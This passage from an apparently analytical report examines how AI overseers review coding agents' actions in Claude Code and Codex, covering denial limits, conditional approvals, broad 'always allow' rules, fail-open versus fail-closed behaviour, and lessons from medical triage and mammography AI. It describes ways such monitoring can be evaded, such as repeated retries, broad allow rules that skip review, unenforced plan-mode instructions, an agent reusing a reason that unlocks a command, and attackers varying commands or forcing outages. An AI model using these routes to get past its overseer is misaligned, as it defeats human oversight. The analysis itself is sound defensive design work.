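Each new attempt gives the overseer another chance to make a mistake. If an overseer misses 10% of harmful actions and its errors are independent, at least one of three harmful attempts gets through 27% of the time, and at least one of 20 gets through 88% of the time. These figures are likely too high, because real overseers probably judge similar requests similarly, but recoverable denials still need a limit.

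| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Denials in a row | 3 | 3 |
| Denials over a longer period | 20 in a session | 10 in the last 50 reviews of the same turn |
| Next step | Auto mode pauses and the user gets permission prompts again | Codex displays a warning and ends the agent's turn |
| No user present | The action doesn't run, and the agent keeps working | No separate rule; the turn ends |

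If an overseer denied 1% of requests at random, the chance of it denying three particular requests in a row would be one in a million. A run of denials therefore suggests that the agent keeps trying the same thing or that the overseer lacks some relevant fact. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean the overseer doesn't know enough about the user's infrastructure, and advises administrators to list the repositories and services they trust.

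Claude Code's longer limit is on total denials, while Codex's is on the rate of denials. With a false block rate of 0.4%, a harmless session reaches 20 denials after 5,000 actions on average, so Claude Code's limit will eventually interrupt an agent that runs for days. Occasional false blocks won't trigger Codex's limit of one denial in five recent reviews, however long the turn lasts. But a limit on the total can catch an agent that makes harmful requests only occasionally, which a limit on the rate would miss.

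After Claude Code pauses auto mode, the user can turn it back on by approving one action. The overseer has just refused that action, and the user may not judge it well. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands that the overseer blocked, although they saw an ordinary prompt without the overseer's objection. When repeated denials trigger a prompt, the user should see that reason and a list of what the agent tried.

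In the design Anthropic first described, reaching a limit ended the process if nobody was there to ask. Anthropic says Claude Code now refuses the action and lets the agent continue. A few false blocks no longer end an overnight run, but the limit no longer stops a persistent agent. Ending the run still seems better for an agent that could do serious damage. Continuing may be better if most of the agent's work is valuable and easy to undo.

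### OSGuard's test of feedback and retries

Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan tested whether feedback makes whole tasks safer, which OpenAI's recovery figure doesn't show. They used 40 desktop tasks that their agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, could already complete, and built 45 versions of them that added a hazard without changing the instructions. In one task, the user wants to clear the YouTube history from a browser. The new version adds history from other sites, which a careless agent would delete too. Every version still had a safe solution.

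The overseer, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, reviewed each of the agent's steps before it ran. If the overseer objected, it gave the agent a short explanation, and the agent proposed another step from the same state. After three rejected proposals, the task ended and counted as a failure. At the end of each task, software checked whether the agent had achieved the goal and left everything else intact. The table compares results on the same 45 tasks with and without the overseer.

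| Result without the overseer | Safe with the overseer | Unsafe with the overseer | Ended after retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed safely (28 tasks) | 27 | 0 | 1 |
| Completed unsafely (17 tasks) | 1 | 15 | 1 |

With the overseer, unsafe completions fell from 37.8% to 33.3% and safe completions stayed at 62.2%. The overseer turned one unsafe completion into a safe one, stopped another task before the agent did harm, and stopped a third that the agent had completed safely without the overseer. Because only three results changed, the whole difference could be due to chance, especially since an agent may act differently each time it runs.

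The main weakness seems to have been detection. The overseer classified 79.9% of the benchmark's 324 separate actions correctly, but only half of the 58 that came from these modified tasks. Feedback can't correct a step that the overseer approves. The test also never had the overseer block steps without explaining why, so it can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the block. Both models date from 2025, and a newer overseer might recognize more of the hazards.

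### Approving with conditions

Each condition below could apply to the branch deletion, and each needs something other than the agent to enforce it.

| Condition | For the branch deletion | What could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| One-time permission | This exact command may run once | The software that records approvals |
| Narrow scope | Only branches that the user created | Access rights on the server |
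| Sandbox | The command runs on a copy of the repository, without network access | The operating system |
| Backup first | Someone can restore every deleted branch | A script that makes the copy and checks it before the deletion starts |
| Later review | A colleague looks at the list of deletions the same day | A log that the agent can't edit, and a server that keeps deleted branches for a week |

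A permission can expire after an event as well as after a single use. Claude Code reuses its approval of a network connection until new content enters the conversation, and then checks that destination again. This makes sense because the new content may have changed what the agent is trying to do. Anthropic explains that Claude Code also discards all such stored verdicts if the user changes the permission mode or the rules.

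OpenAI's internal setup relies heavily on scope limits and sandboxing. OpenAI (2026) lets its staff's agents view and list proposed code changes without approval, but the rule covers only those commands, not the rest of the program. The network policy allows expected sites, blocks listed ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Administrators set some of these requirements, which users can't override.

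#### What a backup is worth

A backup reduces the damage from a harmful action, so the overseer can approve actions it would otherwise have to block. Suppose making a backup has a loss of 0.5 and reduces the loss of a harmful deletion from 100 to 10. If p is the probability of harm, approving on the condition that a backup is made has an expected loss of 0.5 + 10p. With the loss of a false block still at 4, conditional approval has a lower expected loss than plain approval if p is above about 0.6%, and a lower one than blocking if p is below 25%. Without a backup, the overseer would have to block every action with p above 3.8%.

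These figures assume that every backup works. If half of them fail, the average loss from a harmful deletion is 55, and the upper limit falls from 25% to about 6%. An overseer that trusted the agent's claim to have made a backup could therefore approve many deletions that it should have blocked. The overseer should check that the copy is complete, that someone can restore it, and that the agent can't delete it along with the original. Backups also don't help with leaked data, because restoring a file doesn't take it back from whoever has received it.

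#### Reviewing the action later

Later review has the same limitation, because it can prompt a repair but can't prevent the harm. Claude Code lets agents edit most files in the project folder without the overseer's approval. Anthropic justifies this by saying users can review the edits through version control, which keeps earlier versions of each file. That reasoning is weaker for work the user hasn't yet saved there.

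The reviewer also needs a reliable record. OpenAI collects logs of user prompts, approval decisions, tool results and blocked network connections. When security software reports something unusual, an AI system examines these logs and passes its analysis to the security team. A designer who approves actions on condition of later review should specify who will do the review, by when, and how they would undo the action, because the condition has no effect if nobody is responsible for the review.

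#### Why the agent can't be the enforcer

A condition that exists only as an instruction protects the user only as long as the agent follows it. In Claude Code's plan mode, for example, the agent is supposed to research a task and write a plan without changing the user's source files, and the software normally blocks edits until the user approves the plan. In sessions where the user has made it possible to bypass permission checks, the agent still receives the instruction, but Anthropic says the software no longer enforces it. An edit the agent attempts during planning then runs without a permission prompt.

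A condition must also be specific enough for software to check. Software can test "delete only branches whose last author is this user", but not "be careful with shared branches". If an overseer can write conditions in free text, something has to translate them into limits on files, commands, destinations or time. If a condition can't be translated, the overseer should return a different verdict. It would be safer to give the overseer a short list of conditions that the software can already enforce.

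### How "always allow" removes later review

A permission with no limit on time or scope can exempt future actions from review. In Claude Code, software checks each action against the user's rules before the overseer reviews it, and the first matching rule applies. An action that matches an "always allow" rule normally runs without review, so a better overseer would not catch it. If 30% of harmful actions matched such rules, an overseer that caught 90% of the harmful actions it reviewed would catch only 63% of all harmful actions.

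The breadth of a rule matters more than the number of rules. A rule for one test command covers a fairly predictable set of actions, while a rule for every command that begins with "python" covers almost anything, because Python is a general programming language. OpenAI therefore recommends precise rules and warns that broad ones often remove the boundary that Auto-review is supposed to guard.

Many users have written broad rules anyway. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an "allow" rule for shell commands, according to Anthropic. It counts 5% who allow any command and another 43% whose rules have nearly the same effect. At some point, 62% of users had switched off permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command. Trębacz and colleagues found a sizable minority of OpenAI's own users allowing every command that begins with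 "python". People seem to write these rules to escape frequent prompts, so an overseer that interrupts less may also lead fewer people to write them.

Claude Code suspends the user's broadest "allow" rules while auto mode is on. Narrow rules stay in force, and Anthropic acknowledges that a narrow rule can still let through a destructive variation that the rule's author didn't foresee. An optional setting sends every shell command to the overseer regardless of the "allow" rules, but this delays each command.

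A designer who offers "always allow" could make the rule expire, restrict it to one project, and show the user which recent commands it would have covered. The designer should also make sure hard denials override the rule. Otherwise a user who clicks once on a harmless command may waive a protection without realizing it.

### When no verdict arrives

If the overseer returns no usable verdict, a system that lets the action run "fails open", and a system that holds or denies it "fails closed".

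A timeout usually has causes unrelated to the action, such as an overloaded server or a slow network, so it is not evidence of harm. In Wald's sequential test, its likelihood ratio would be close to 1, so the probability of harm would barely change. An agent that mistakes a timeout for a denial may give up a good approach and try a worse one. OpenAI therefore has Codex report timeouts and denials separately.

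The software still has to either approve the action (fail open) or block it (fail closed), and there are two reasons to block it. First, a false block may do little harm if the agent can simply try again in a minute. Suppose that 2% of actions are harmful, as in the first section's batch of 1,000, and that a false approval does 100 units of harm. Failing open then does 2 units of expected harm per action. Failing closed does 3.92 if a false block does 4 units of harm, but at most 0.98 if being able to retry reduces that to 1 or less. Second, failing open gives attackers a reason to cause an outage.

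The best response also depends on the cause. Anthropic's *Error reference* describes three cases:

- If the overseer's model is overloaded, Claude Code doesn't approve the action and tells the agent to wait briefly and retry.
- If the overseer's answer is unreadable, Claude Code blocks the action. A retry usually works.
- If the conversation has become too long for the overseer to read, retrying can't help, so the user gets a permission prompt. In May 2026, an unattended run ended at this point.

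In all three cases the agent can still read files, search and edit within its working folder, because those actions don't need the overseer. This makes failing closed much easier to tolerate than if every action had to wait for the overseer.

Claude Code denies an action if a separate safety check refuses to let the overseer's model process the request, but Anthropic doesn't count these denials towards the limits on repeated blocks. Unlike an overload, the safety check's refusal could depend on the content of the action, so a designer should log it separately and might reasonably send the case to a person.

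OpenAI applies the same principle on a larger scale. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the models running on the company's research infrastructure and can halt their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If Control Room goes down, the models' output stops too. An outage could interrupt a lot of legitimate research, so OpenAI has a strong reason to keep the system running.

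## What clinical triage and medical alerts show

Hospitals sort patients into categories every day and often learn afterwards which decisions were wrong. AI overseers don't have a comparable record yet, so clinical studies are some of the best available evidence on what happens when an organization adds a verdict, makes one stricter or lets software decide which cases people examine closely.

### The Emergency Severity Index

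Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. According to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), 94% of US emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a scale from level 1, the most urgent, to level 5. A nurse assigns the level by answering up to four questions in order.

| Step | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | Does the patient need a lifesaving intervention immediately? | Yes: level 1. No: go to B |
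| B | Is the patient at high risk? | Yes: level 2. No: go to C |
| C | How many kinds of resources will the patient need? | None: level 5. One: level 4. Two or more: go to D |
| D | Are the vital signs in the danger zone? | Yes: consider level 2. No: level 3 |

For adults, version 4 of the scale puts the danger zone at a heart rate above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute or blood oxygen below 92%. Step C counts kinds of resources, not individual tests. *Emergency Severity Index, Version 4* (Gilboy, Tanabe and colleagues, 2005) gives the example that three blood tests are one resource, while a blood test and a chest X-ray are two. A patient with a twisted ankle who needs only an X-ray is therefore at level 4. A patient with stomach pain who needs blood tests and a scan is at level 3, but the nurse may choose level 2 if the patient's heart rate is 125.

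Steps A and B are about danger, but step C is about how much work the patient will require. An overseer's designer may want to rate these separately, because an action's danger doesn't determine how long it takes to review. The ESI also leaves out how long a patient may wait, which is part of a full verdict. It determines only who should go first, whereas the Australasian, Canadian and Manchester triage scales set a maximum wait for each level.

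Version 4 described a high-risk patient as one "you would put in your last open bed". The Emergency Nurses Association reports that nurses in crowded departments tended to choose levels according to how many beds were free. The 2023 edition dropped two questions from step B, partly to discourage this. An overseer that considers the length of the review queue could make the same mistake. Escalating fewer cases when reviewers are busy makes sense, but the overseer should do so by raising the threshold for escalation, without changing its estimate of the risk. Otherwise, actions will appear safer in the logs whenever reviewers are short of time.

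### Three levels compared with five

Undertriage means rating a patient as less urgent than they are, and overtriage means rating them as more urgent. An emergency department in the southeastern United States measured nurses' ratings on its three-level scale, then again after switching to a five-level one.

| | Three levels | Five levels |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between ratings (weighted kappa: 0 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.53 | 0.68 |
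| Sensitivity | 58% | 68% |
| Specificity | 83% | 91% |
| Undertriage | 28% | 12% |

The old three-level scale had put 59% of patients in its bottom level. The new one put 38% in level 3, 41% in level 4 and 13% in level 5. Less experienced nurses had been more likely to undertriage with three levels.

These results favour five levels, but each column is based on only about 300 ratings, and the two sets of ratings came from different periods. The department also changed the rules for choosing a level, which may explain much of the improvement. *Performance of a three-level triage scale in live triage encounters* tested a three-level scale on 151 patients in Hong Kong and found a sensitivity of 68.2% and a specificity of 99.2%. The sensitivity is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 45% to 86%, and the patients and definitions differed. Still, the study gives little reason to think three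 levels can't work. A designer should probably write clear tests for the existing verdicts before adding new ones.

### Undertriage and overtriage

The largest study of these errors covers 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Kaiser Permanente emergency departments in Northern California. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) compared the level each nurse assigned with the care the patient later received. For instance, a level 3 patient who needed a ventilator counted as undertriaged, and a level 2 patient who used fewer than two kinds of resources counted as overtriaged.

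By these definitions, nurses undertriaged 3.3% of visits and overtriaged 28.9%. The undertriage rate is low because most patients aren't critically ill. Of the patients who needed critical care, nurses put 65.9% in level 1 or 2, so about a third received a lower priority. The choice of denominator matters just as much when measuring an overseer's false approvals.

The middle level accounted for 61% of all visits. When so many patients share a level, it is little help in deciding which of them to treat first. An "ask" verdict that covered most of an agent's actions would have the same problem.

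Sax and colleagues judged the nurses with hindsight, and some patients deteriorated after triage in ways no nurse could have predicted. The measure is also slightly circular, because doctors may order more tests for patients the nurse rated as urgent, which makes the rating look right. Sax and colleagues estimate that about two-thirds of the undertriage may have been less clinically important.

#### Errors that a threshold can't fix

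Rates of undertriage varied threefold between hospitals. After adjustment for other factors, Black patients had an 18.5% higher relative risk of undertriage than White patients and a 4.6% higher relative risk of overtriage. Moving a threshold can't correct this pattern, because it reduces one error while increasing the other. When both errors are more common in one group, the nurses are separating urgent from non-urgent cases less well in that group. If an overseer makes more false approvals and more false blocks on one kind of task, such as database work, than on others, its designer should look for missing information before adjusting the threshold.

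Some of the missing information is easy to get. Some level 3 patients should have been at level 2 because of a drug they needed. For about half of them, that drug was concentrated dextrose, which treats low blood sugar. More than half of the patients who needed dextrose were taking insulin or a sulfonylurea, which can cause low blood sugar. Sax and colleagues suggest that the patient's record could flag these drugs. The equivalent for an overseer is an automatic check for a known danger sign, such as a branch that holds other people's work.

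#### Why trauma systems tolerate overtriage

Ambulance crews have to decide within minutes whether to take an injured person to a trauma centre, which has surgeons and operating rooms ready. Someone with internal bleeding may die if the crew undertriages them and takes them to a hospital that can't operate, whereas overtriaging someone with a broken wrist takes up the trauma team's time. Early signs of serious injury are unreliable, so a system that misses few serious injuries has to send many people with minor ones to the trauma centre too. Trauma systems accept this because undertriage does much more harm than overtriage.

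*The Diagnostic Evaluation of the SINEH Cardiopulmonary Triage Scale* shows the same tradeoff between two scales for chest pain and breathlessness, compared in 145 patients. The specialized scale undertriaged 4.13% and overtriaged 25.5%, while the ESI undertriaged 1.3% and overtriaged 65.5%. Choosing the ESI therefore avoids 2.8 undertriaged patients in every 100 but adds 40 overtriaged ones. It is the better choice if an undertriage is more than about 14 times as bad as an overtriage. In this report's running example, a false approval is 25 times as bad as a false block. At that ratio the ESI would be better, even though it is wrong about two-thirds of patients. However, the difference in undertriage could easily be due to chance.

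Overtriage also becomes more harmful when an emergency department is full. Each patient given too high a triage level then takes a bed or a nurse from someone else, and long waits in emergency departments are associated with higher mortality. Similarly, when an overseer's reviewers are busy, escalating every doubtful action takes their time away from actions that need it more.

#### Triage as a way to order the queue

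An emergency department still treats its level 5 patients, only later, so its levels are closer to priorities in a review queue than to "approve" and "block". Even a mediocre ranking would help in the earlier example, where an overseer escalated 400 cases a day, 80 of them harmful, to a reviewer who had time for 240. The reviewer took cases in random order and saw 48 of the harmful ones. If the overseer marked cases as urgent with the accuracy of the Kaiser nurses, a sensitivity of 65.9% and a specificity of 83.4%, it would mark about 53 harmful and 53 harmless cases. The reviewer would start with those and see about 12 more harmful cases in the remaining time, for a total of 65. If unanswered cases run by default and the reviewer catches 75% of the harmful cases they see, 31 harmful actions would run instead of 44.

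Triage is safer than an overseer's approval for two reasons. Staff can reassess a patient in the waiting room and raise the triage level, but if an overseer wrongly approves deleting a file, the file is gone by the time anyone looks again. An agent may also adapt to the overseer in a way that an illness doesn't adapt to a nurse, so error rates measured on past actions may not hold for later ones.

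### Categories for cases in the middle

Radiologists in many countries describe mammograms (breast X-rays) with BI-RADS, a set of numbered categories from the American College of Radiology. Two are for cases that the radiologist can't settle immediately.

Category 0 means the assessment is incomplete. The radiologist needs further images, or earlier mammograms for comparison, and assigns a final category once they arrive. Category 0 is a well-specified request for information, in the sense used here, because the radiologist specifies what is missing and the category is meant to be temporary. An overseer's request could likewise stay open until someone replaces it with a final verdict.

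Category 3 means "probably benign", with at most a 2% chance of cancer. The patient avoids a biopsy for now and returns for another examination, usually after six months. This conditional approval depends on the radiologist having done the additional imaging first, on any cancer growing slowly enough for the later examination to be useful, and on the clinic making sure the patient comes back.

The second requirement is the hardest to meet for an agent's actions. A change to a website's settings might meet it, because someone can watch the error rate for an hour and reverse the change, but an email containing a password doesn't. A designer who wants a "probably fine, check later" verdict should therefore restrict it to kinds of action where the check would come in time, whatever probability the overseer assigns to the action being safe.

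#### Asking too often, or too late

Radiologists sometimes request more imaging when they don't need it. *Artificial intelligence in breast imaging* describes a review of images from 1,010 patients whom radiologists had recalled with category 0, meaning that they needed more imaging to reach an assessment. With an AI system's help, radiologists with moderate experience could recall fewer of these patients without missing any high-grade tumours. In some of those cases, the existing images evidently held enough information. An overseer that often requests more information might similarly do better by re-examining what it already has.

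The opposite mistake is to clear a case that deserved another test. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* reports a randomized trial of a remedy. An AI tool scored mammograms that radiologists had already judged negative, and the researchers invited the women with the top 6.9% of scores to take part. One of the trial's two groups then received an MRI scan, which can reveal cancers that a mammogram doesn't. A high score therefore led to a different test, not directly to a diagnosis or a biopsy. An overseer could similarly run a read-only check on the riskiest few percent of the actions it was about to approve. The user would see no extra prompts unless the check found something.

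#### Auditing the indeterminate category

Pathologists classify cell samples from thyroid lumps with a standard set of categories, the Bethesda System. One category, "atypia of undetermined significance", is for samples that look neither clearly benign nor suspicious enough for a stronger label. The usual next steps are a repeat sample, a genetic test or diagnostic surgery. Laboratories differ widely in how often they use the category, partly because their patients differ and partly because some pathologists are quicker to call a sample indeterminate.

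The Bethesda System therefore recommends that laboratories report no more than about 10% of samples as indeterminate. A laboratory can check its own rate against this limit, and can also compare its number of indeterminate results with its number of malignant ones. The second comparison partly allows for patient mix, since a hospital that receives many cancer patients will have more of both. Laboratories also follow up indeterminate samples to see how many turn out to be cancer.

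All three checks would work for an "ask" or "abstain" verdict. Suppose two overseers review similar work, and one asks about 4% of actions while the other asks about 20%. If both let through the same number of harmful actions, the second is probably using the verdict to avoid decisions it could make. But a ceiling on how often an overseer asks could, on its own, push it to guess, so the designer should also watch the error rate on the cases it decides itself.

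The comparison is weakest on follow-up, because there is none for actions that an overseer blocks. Even in thyroid medicine follow-up is incomplete, because surgeons remove only some of the indeterminate lumps, usually the more worrying ones. The cancer rate among removed lumps therefore overstates the rate among all indeterminate lumps.

### A hard stop that worked and had to end

Software for prescribing drugs warns doctors about dangerous combinations, and doctors override most of the warnings. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a randomized trial in which researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tested a much stronger warning. The warning was about combining warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which makes bleeding from warfarin much more likely.

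The trial randomly assigned 1,971 doctors and nurse practitioners to an intervention group or a control group. When a clinician in the intervention group ordered one drug for a patient already taking the other, the software refused the order. The clinician could get around this by calling a pharmacist, or by entering that the antibiotic was to prevent one particular kind of pneumonia. In the control group, a pharmacist phoned the clinician about the risk, which was the hospitals' existing practice.

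The desired response was that the drug was not reordered within ten minutes. This happened after 57% of the 194 alerts in the intervention group, and on 13.5% of the 148 occasions when an alert would have been triggered in the control group. The desired response was most common in the first three months and then steadily declined, but the groups still differed at the end.

Four patients in the intervention group had problems with their treatment:

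- One received the antibiotic three days late.
- One, who was critically ill, did not get the antibiotic they needed to prevent an infection.
- Two received warfarin late, by one day and by three days.

The affected patients' records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. The hospital's ethics board still considered the delays serious enough to stop the trial early. Before the trial, the board had been so sure the alert would work that it questioned whether withholding it from the control group was ethical.

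#### Weighing the delays

At the control group's rate, about 26 of the 194 alerts would have ended as intended, but 111 did. The hard stop therefore changed about 85 responses. Four treatment problems followed, or about one for every 21 changed responses. On these figures, the hard stop was worthwhile only if preventing one combined order did more than about a twentieth as much good as one treatment problem did harm. The trial didn't measure how much bleeding the alert prevented, so nobody can say whether this was the case. The 194 alerts also involved only 52 patients, so the hard stop protected at most 52 people.

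The running example assigns every false block a loss of 4, but in this trial most refusals probably mattered little and a few could have been dangerous. An average doesn't show this difference, so a designer should estimate the loss separately for urgent work, such as restoring a failed server, where blocking the work for an hour could do more damage than the risky command.

A refusal can also fall between the soft and hard denials described earlier. The prescriber couldn't lift this alert just by insisting, but a pharmacist could. The equivalent for an agent is a block that a named colleague can override but the user can't. This would suit a command that affects other people's data, as long as the colleague answers quickly.

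The second way around the alert, the pneumonia exception, would be risky with an agent. Clinicians used it for only seven alerts, presumably because most of them wouldn't enter a false reason in a patient's record. An agent that discovers that one reason unlocks a command may learn to give it every time, so someone other than the agent has to verify any exception.

The trial is not typical of prescribing alerts. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies and found that almost all reported better prescribing, and that most of those that measured patients' outcomes reported that these improved too. It mentions this trial as an exception, along with a study in which surgical infections rose after an alert encouraged shorter courses of preventive antibiotics in heart surgery. Each alert did what its designers wanted, but harm appeared elsewhere.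 The Pennsylvania researchers noticed the delays because they looked for them every month. An overseer's false approval rate could similarly fall while legitimate work suffers in a way that nobody is measuring.

### Alerts in tiers

A hospital can match the strength of each alert to the danger instead of making every alert stronger. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) analysed 71,350 alerts from one year at two hospitals that used the same software to detect interactions. One hospital displayed alerts differently according to severity and refused the most dangerous combinations, while the other displayed all alerts alike.

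| Alerts that clinicians complied with | Tiered | Not tiered |
|---|---|---|
| All alerts | 29% | 10% |
| Most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Moderately severe | 29% | 10% |

The 100% figure doesn't show how clinicians behave, because the software gave them no choice. The moderate alerts are more informative, because clinicians at both hospitals could override them. Clinicians complied with these nearly three times as often where the alerts were tiered. Tiering may not explain the whole difference, since the researchers didn't assign the two designs at random and the hospitals may have differed in other ways.

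A later change at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston gives some support to the finding. In 2015 the hospital replaced its own record system with a commercial one. The old system blocked the most dangerous drug combinations, required a reason for overriding moderate alerts and displayed mild ones without interrupting. As the hospital had set it up, the new system interrupted doctors for all three levels of alert, required no reason and let them dismiss several alerts with a single click. Drug interaction alerts rose from about 2 to about 11 per 100 orders. Acceptance fell from 100% to 8.4% for the most severe alerts and from 29.3% to 7.5% for moderate ones.

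The drop in acceptance seems to have had less to do with the number of alerts than with their form and timing. When the hospital later halved the number of alerts by switching off the mildest ones, acceptance rose only from 9.1% to 12.7% for the most severe alerts and from 6.9% to 9.2% for moderate ones. Acceptance had also fallen under the new system for the same pairs of drugs. The new system displayed alerts when the doctor signed the order, after most of the work was done, while the old one displayed them as soon as the doctor chose the drug. But doctors may already have learned to ignore the alerts, and removing some may have come too late to restore their trust.

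This evidence suggests that approval fatigue among users of coding agents depends on more than the number of prompts, which is the usual explanation. Reducing the number may help little if a prompt to delete a database looks like a prompt to list a folder and one click dismisses either. A designer could make the dangerous prompt look different, require a separate action from the user, and show the prompt when the agent chooses its approach rather than after an hour of work.

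Compliance is a poor measure of success, however, because some overrides are correct. A doctor may reasonably prescribe two interacting drugs and monitor the patient. A randomized trial in nine intensive care units used a better measure, the number of high-risk combinations that patients received. AONL's *Tailored ICU alerts lead to decrease in high-risk DDIs* reports that this number fell by 12% when the software issued fewer alerts, limited to combinations that were high-risk in intensive care. The result may not hold in other settings.

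Experts can list dangerous pairs of drugs in advance, and a pair stays dangerous. They agree about which pairs are most and least dangerous, though much less about those in between. An overseer can't rely on a list alone, because an agent can write a command that nobody has seen before. The overseer has to judge how severe an action is as well as whether it is permitted, and a mistake in either judgment can put the action in the wrong tier. That is a further reason to put the most dangerous known actions under fixed rules, like Claude Code's "deny" rules, and leave the overseer to sort the rest.

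### AI that triages mammograms

In the studies so far, people or fixed rules set the category. Large breast screening trials have instead used an AI model to set how much attention radiologists give each case. In Sweden and Germany, two radiologists normally read every mammogram.

#### MASAI

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* describes. The AI's score could therefore reduce the number of radiologists who read an examination, but the AI never cleared a woman by itself.

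*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports a trial in which screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. That is 29% more, with 44% less reading for radiologists. But finding more cancers at screening doesn't prove that fewer were missed, so the trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, those diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years.

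In the final results, published in January 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts as 82 and 93. The ratio of the rates is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the apparent 12% reduction could be due to chance. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI support as no worse if the interval ruled out an increase of 20% or more, which it just does. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a statistically significant difference, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

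The sensitivity figures and interval cancer counts together imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI support and 262 without. That is about 76 more cancers found at screening, but only 11 fewer interval cancers followed. Most of the additional cancers would evidently not have led to a diagnosis within two years if screening had missed them. Finding some of them early may have been valuable, but others may never have harmed the woman. Similarly, when an overseer blocks more actions, many of the additional ones may be actions that would have done no harm, so the harm that still gets through is a better test of the overseer than the number of actions it blocks.

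#### PRAIM

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on the German PRAIM study, which followed 461,818 women at 12 sites. The study's AI system gave one of two verdicts, or none when it was not confident. The table covers the 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used the AI.

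| AI output | Share of examinations | What it triggered | Median reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Normal" | 59.4% | A tag in the radiologist's list; the radiologist still read the images | 16 seconds |
| None | 39.1% | Ordinary reading | 30 seconds |
| "Safety net" | 1.5% | An alert marking the suspicious area, but only if the radiologist had judged the images unsuspicious | 99 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, radiologists with AI support found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women and those without it found 5.7, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Those with AI support recalled slightly fewer women for further tests, 37.4 per 1,000 against 38.3, a difference that could be due to chance. More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never become invasive, so the benefit to patients is less certain than the increase in detection.

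The safety net appeared on screen 2,233 times. Radiologists changed their minds in 1,077 of those cases, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 alerts they rejected were for examinations that also showed cancer. Radiologists also sent 8,032 examinations for further discussion despite a "normal" tag, and found 20 cancers among them.

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the examinations tagged "normal". Reading would have fallen by 56.7%, recalls would have been 15% lower than in the control group, and cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher. This scenario is the study's closest match to an overseer that approves actions by itself. But the calculation can include only cancers that somebody found. A radiologist who spends 16 seconds on images because of the tag may miss a cancer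 that the AI also missed, and that cancer would appear only in later follow-up.

The evidence is also weaker than MASAI's because radiologists chose when to use the AI, and some read the easy examinations with it and switched to other software for the rest. The researchers had to change their analysis to correct for this. Some of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the system.

#### Warning the reviewer after they decide

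The safety net's timing is worth copying. The radiologist commits to a judgement first and sees the AI's objection only if the two disagree. This avoids the problem in the wildlife-photograph experiment, where people who saw a model's prediction beforehand tended to follow its mistakes. An overseer could likewise show its objection only when a person is about to approve a command that the overseer considers dangerous.

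Late warnings would probably bring only a limited gain. If a late warning from the classifier had changed the minds of Anthropic's testers as often as late warnings changed the radiologists' minds (48%), the testers would have caught about half of the dangerous commands, far fewer than the classifier caught alone. A late warning therefore seems most useful when a person has to make the decision anyway, for example because only they can give permission.

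#### What screening has that overseers lack

Both screening studies support using a model to decide which cases people examine most closely, but neither tests the model against someone trying to defeat it. Unlike a tumour, an attacker who can see the overseer's verdicts can try several versions of a malicious command to find one that gets a low score.

Screening programmes also learn of many of their mistakes, because a woman with an interval cancer (one diagnosed between screenings, after a clear result) eventually sees a doctor, and a registry can link her diagnosis to the earlier mammogram. A designer could build a rough equivalent by tracing each reported incident back to the overseer's verdict and by having people examine a random sample of approved actions. The sample is needed because some harms, such as a stolen password, may cause no visible incident for months.

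The meaning of a verdict can also change when the model changes. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of the AI from MASAI on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. It gave the top score to 44.5% of interval cancers, which radiologists had missed, compared with 45.0% for the older version. The upgrade improved the AI mainly on cancers that people were already finding. A new version of an overseer should therefore be tested separately on harmful actions that earlier reviewers approved.

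Moving a model to a new place can have a similar effect. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when 12 British sites ran Google's mammography AI on 9,266 cases without letting it influence care, the images differed enough from the earlier test data that the threshold had to be recalibrated. An overseer tuned on one company's code could need the same recalibration at another. A trial period in which the overseer records verdicts without enforcing them would reveal the problem before it disrupted anyone's work.

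## Training an overseer to choose when to defer

A designer can use labelled cases from a new site to recalibrate a threshold, and also to train the overseer to recognize which cases it should pass on. Machine learning has two main methods for this training. With selective prediction, a model answers only the cases it is most likely to get right. Learning to defer also takes into account how well the next decider would do on each case.

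### Selective prediction

A selective predictor is a model plus a rule for when to abstain, usually a minimum confidence score. Its coverage is the share of cases it answers, and its selective risk is its error rate on those cases.

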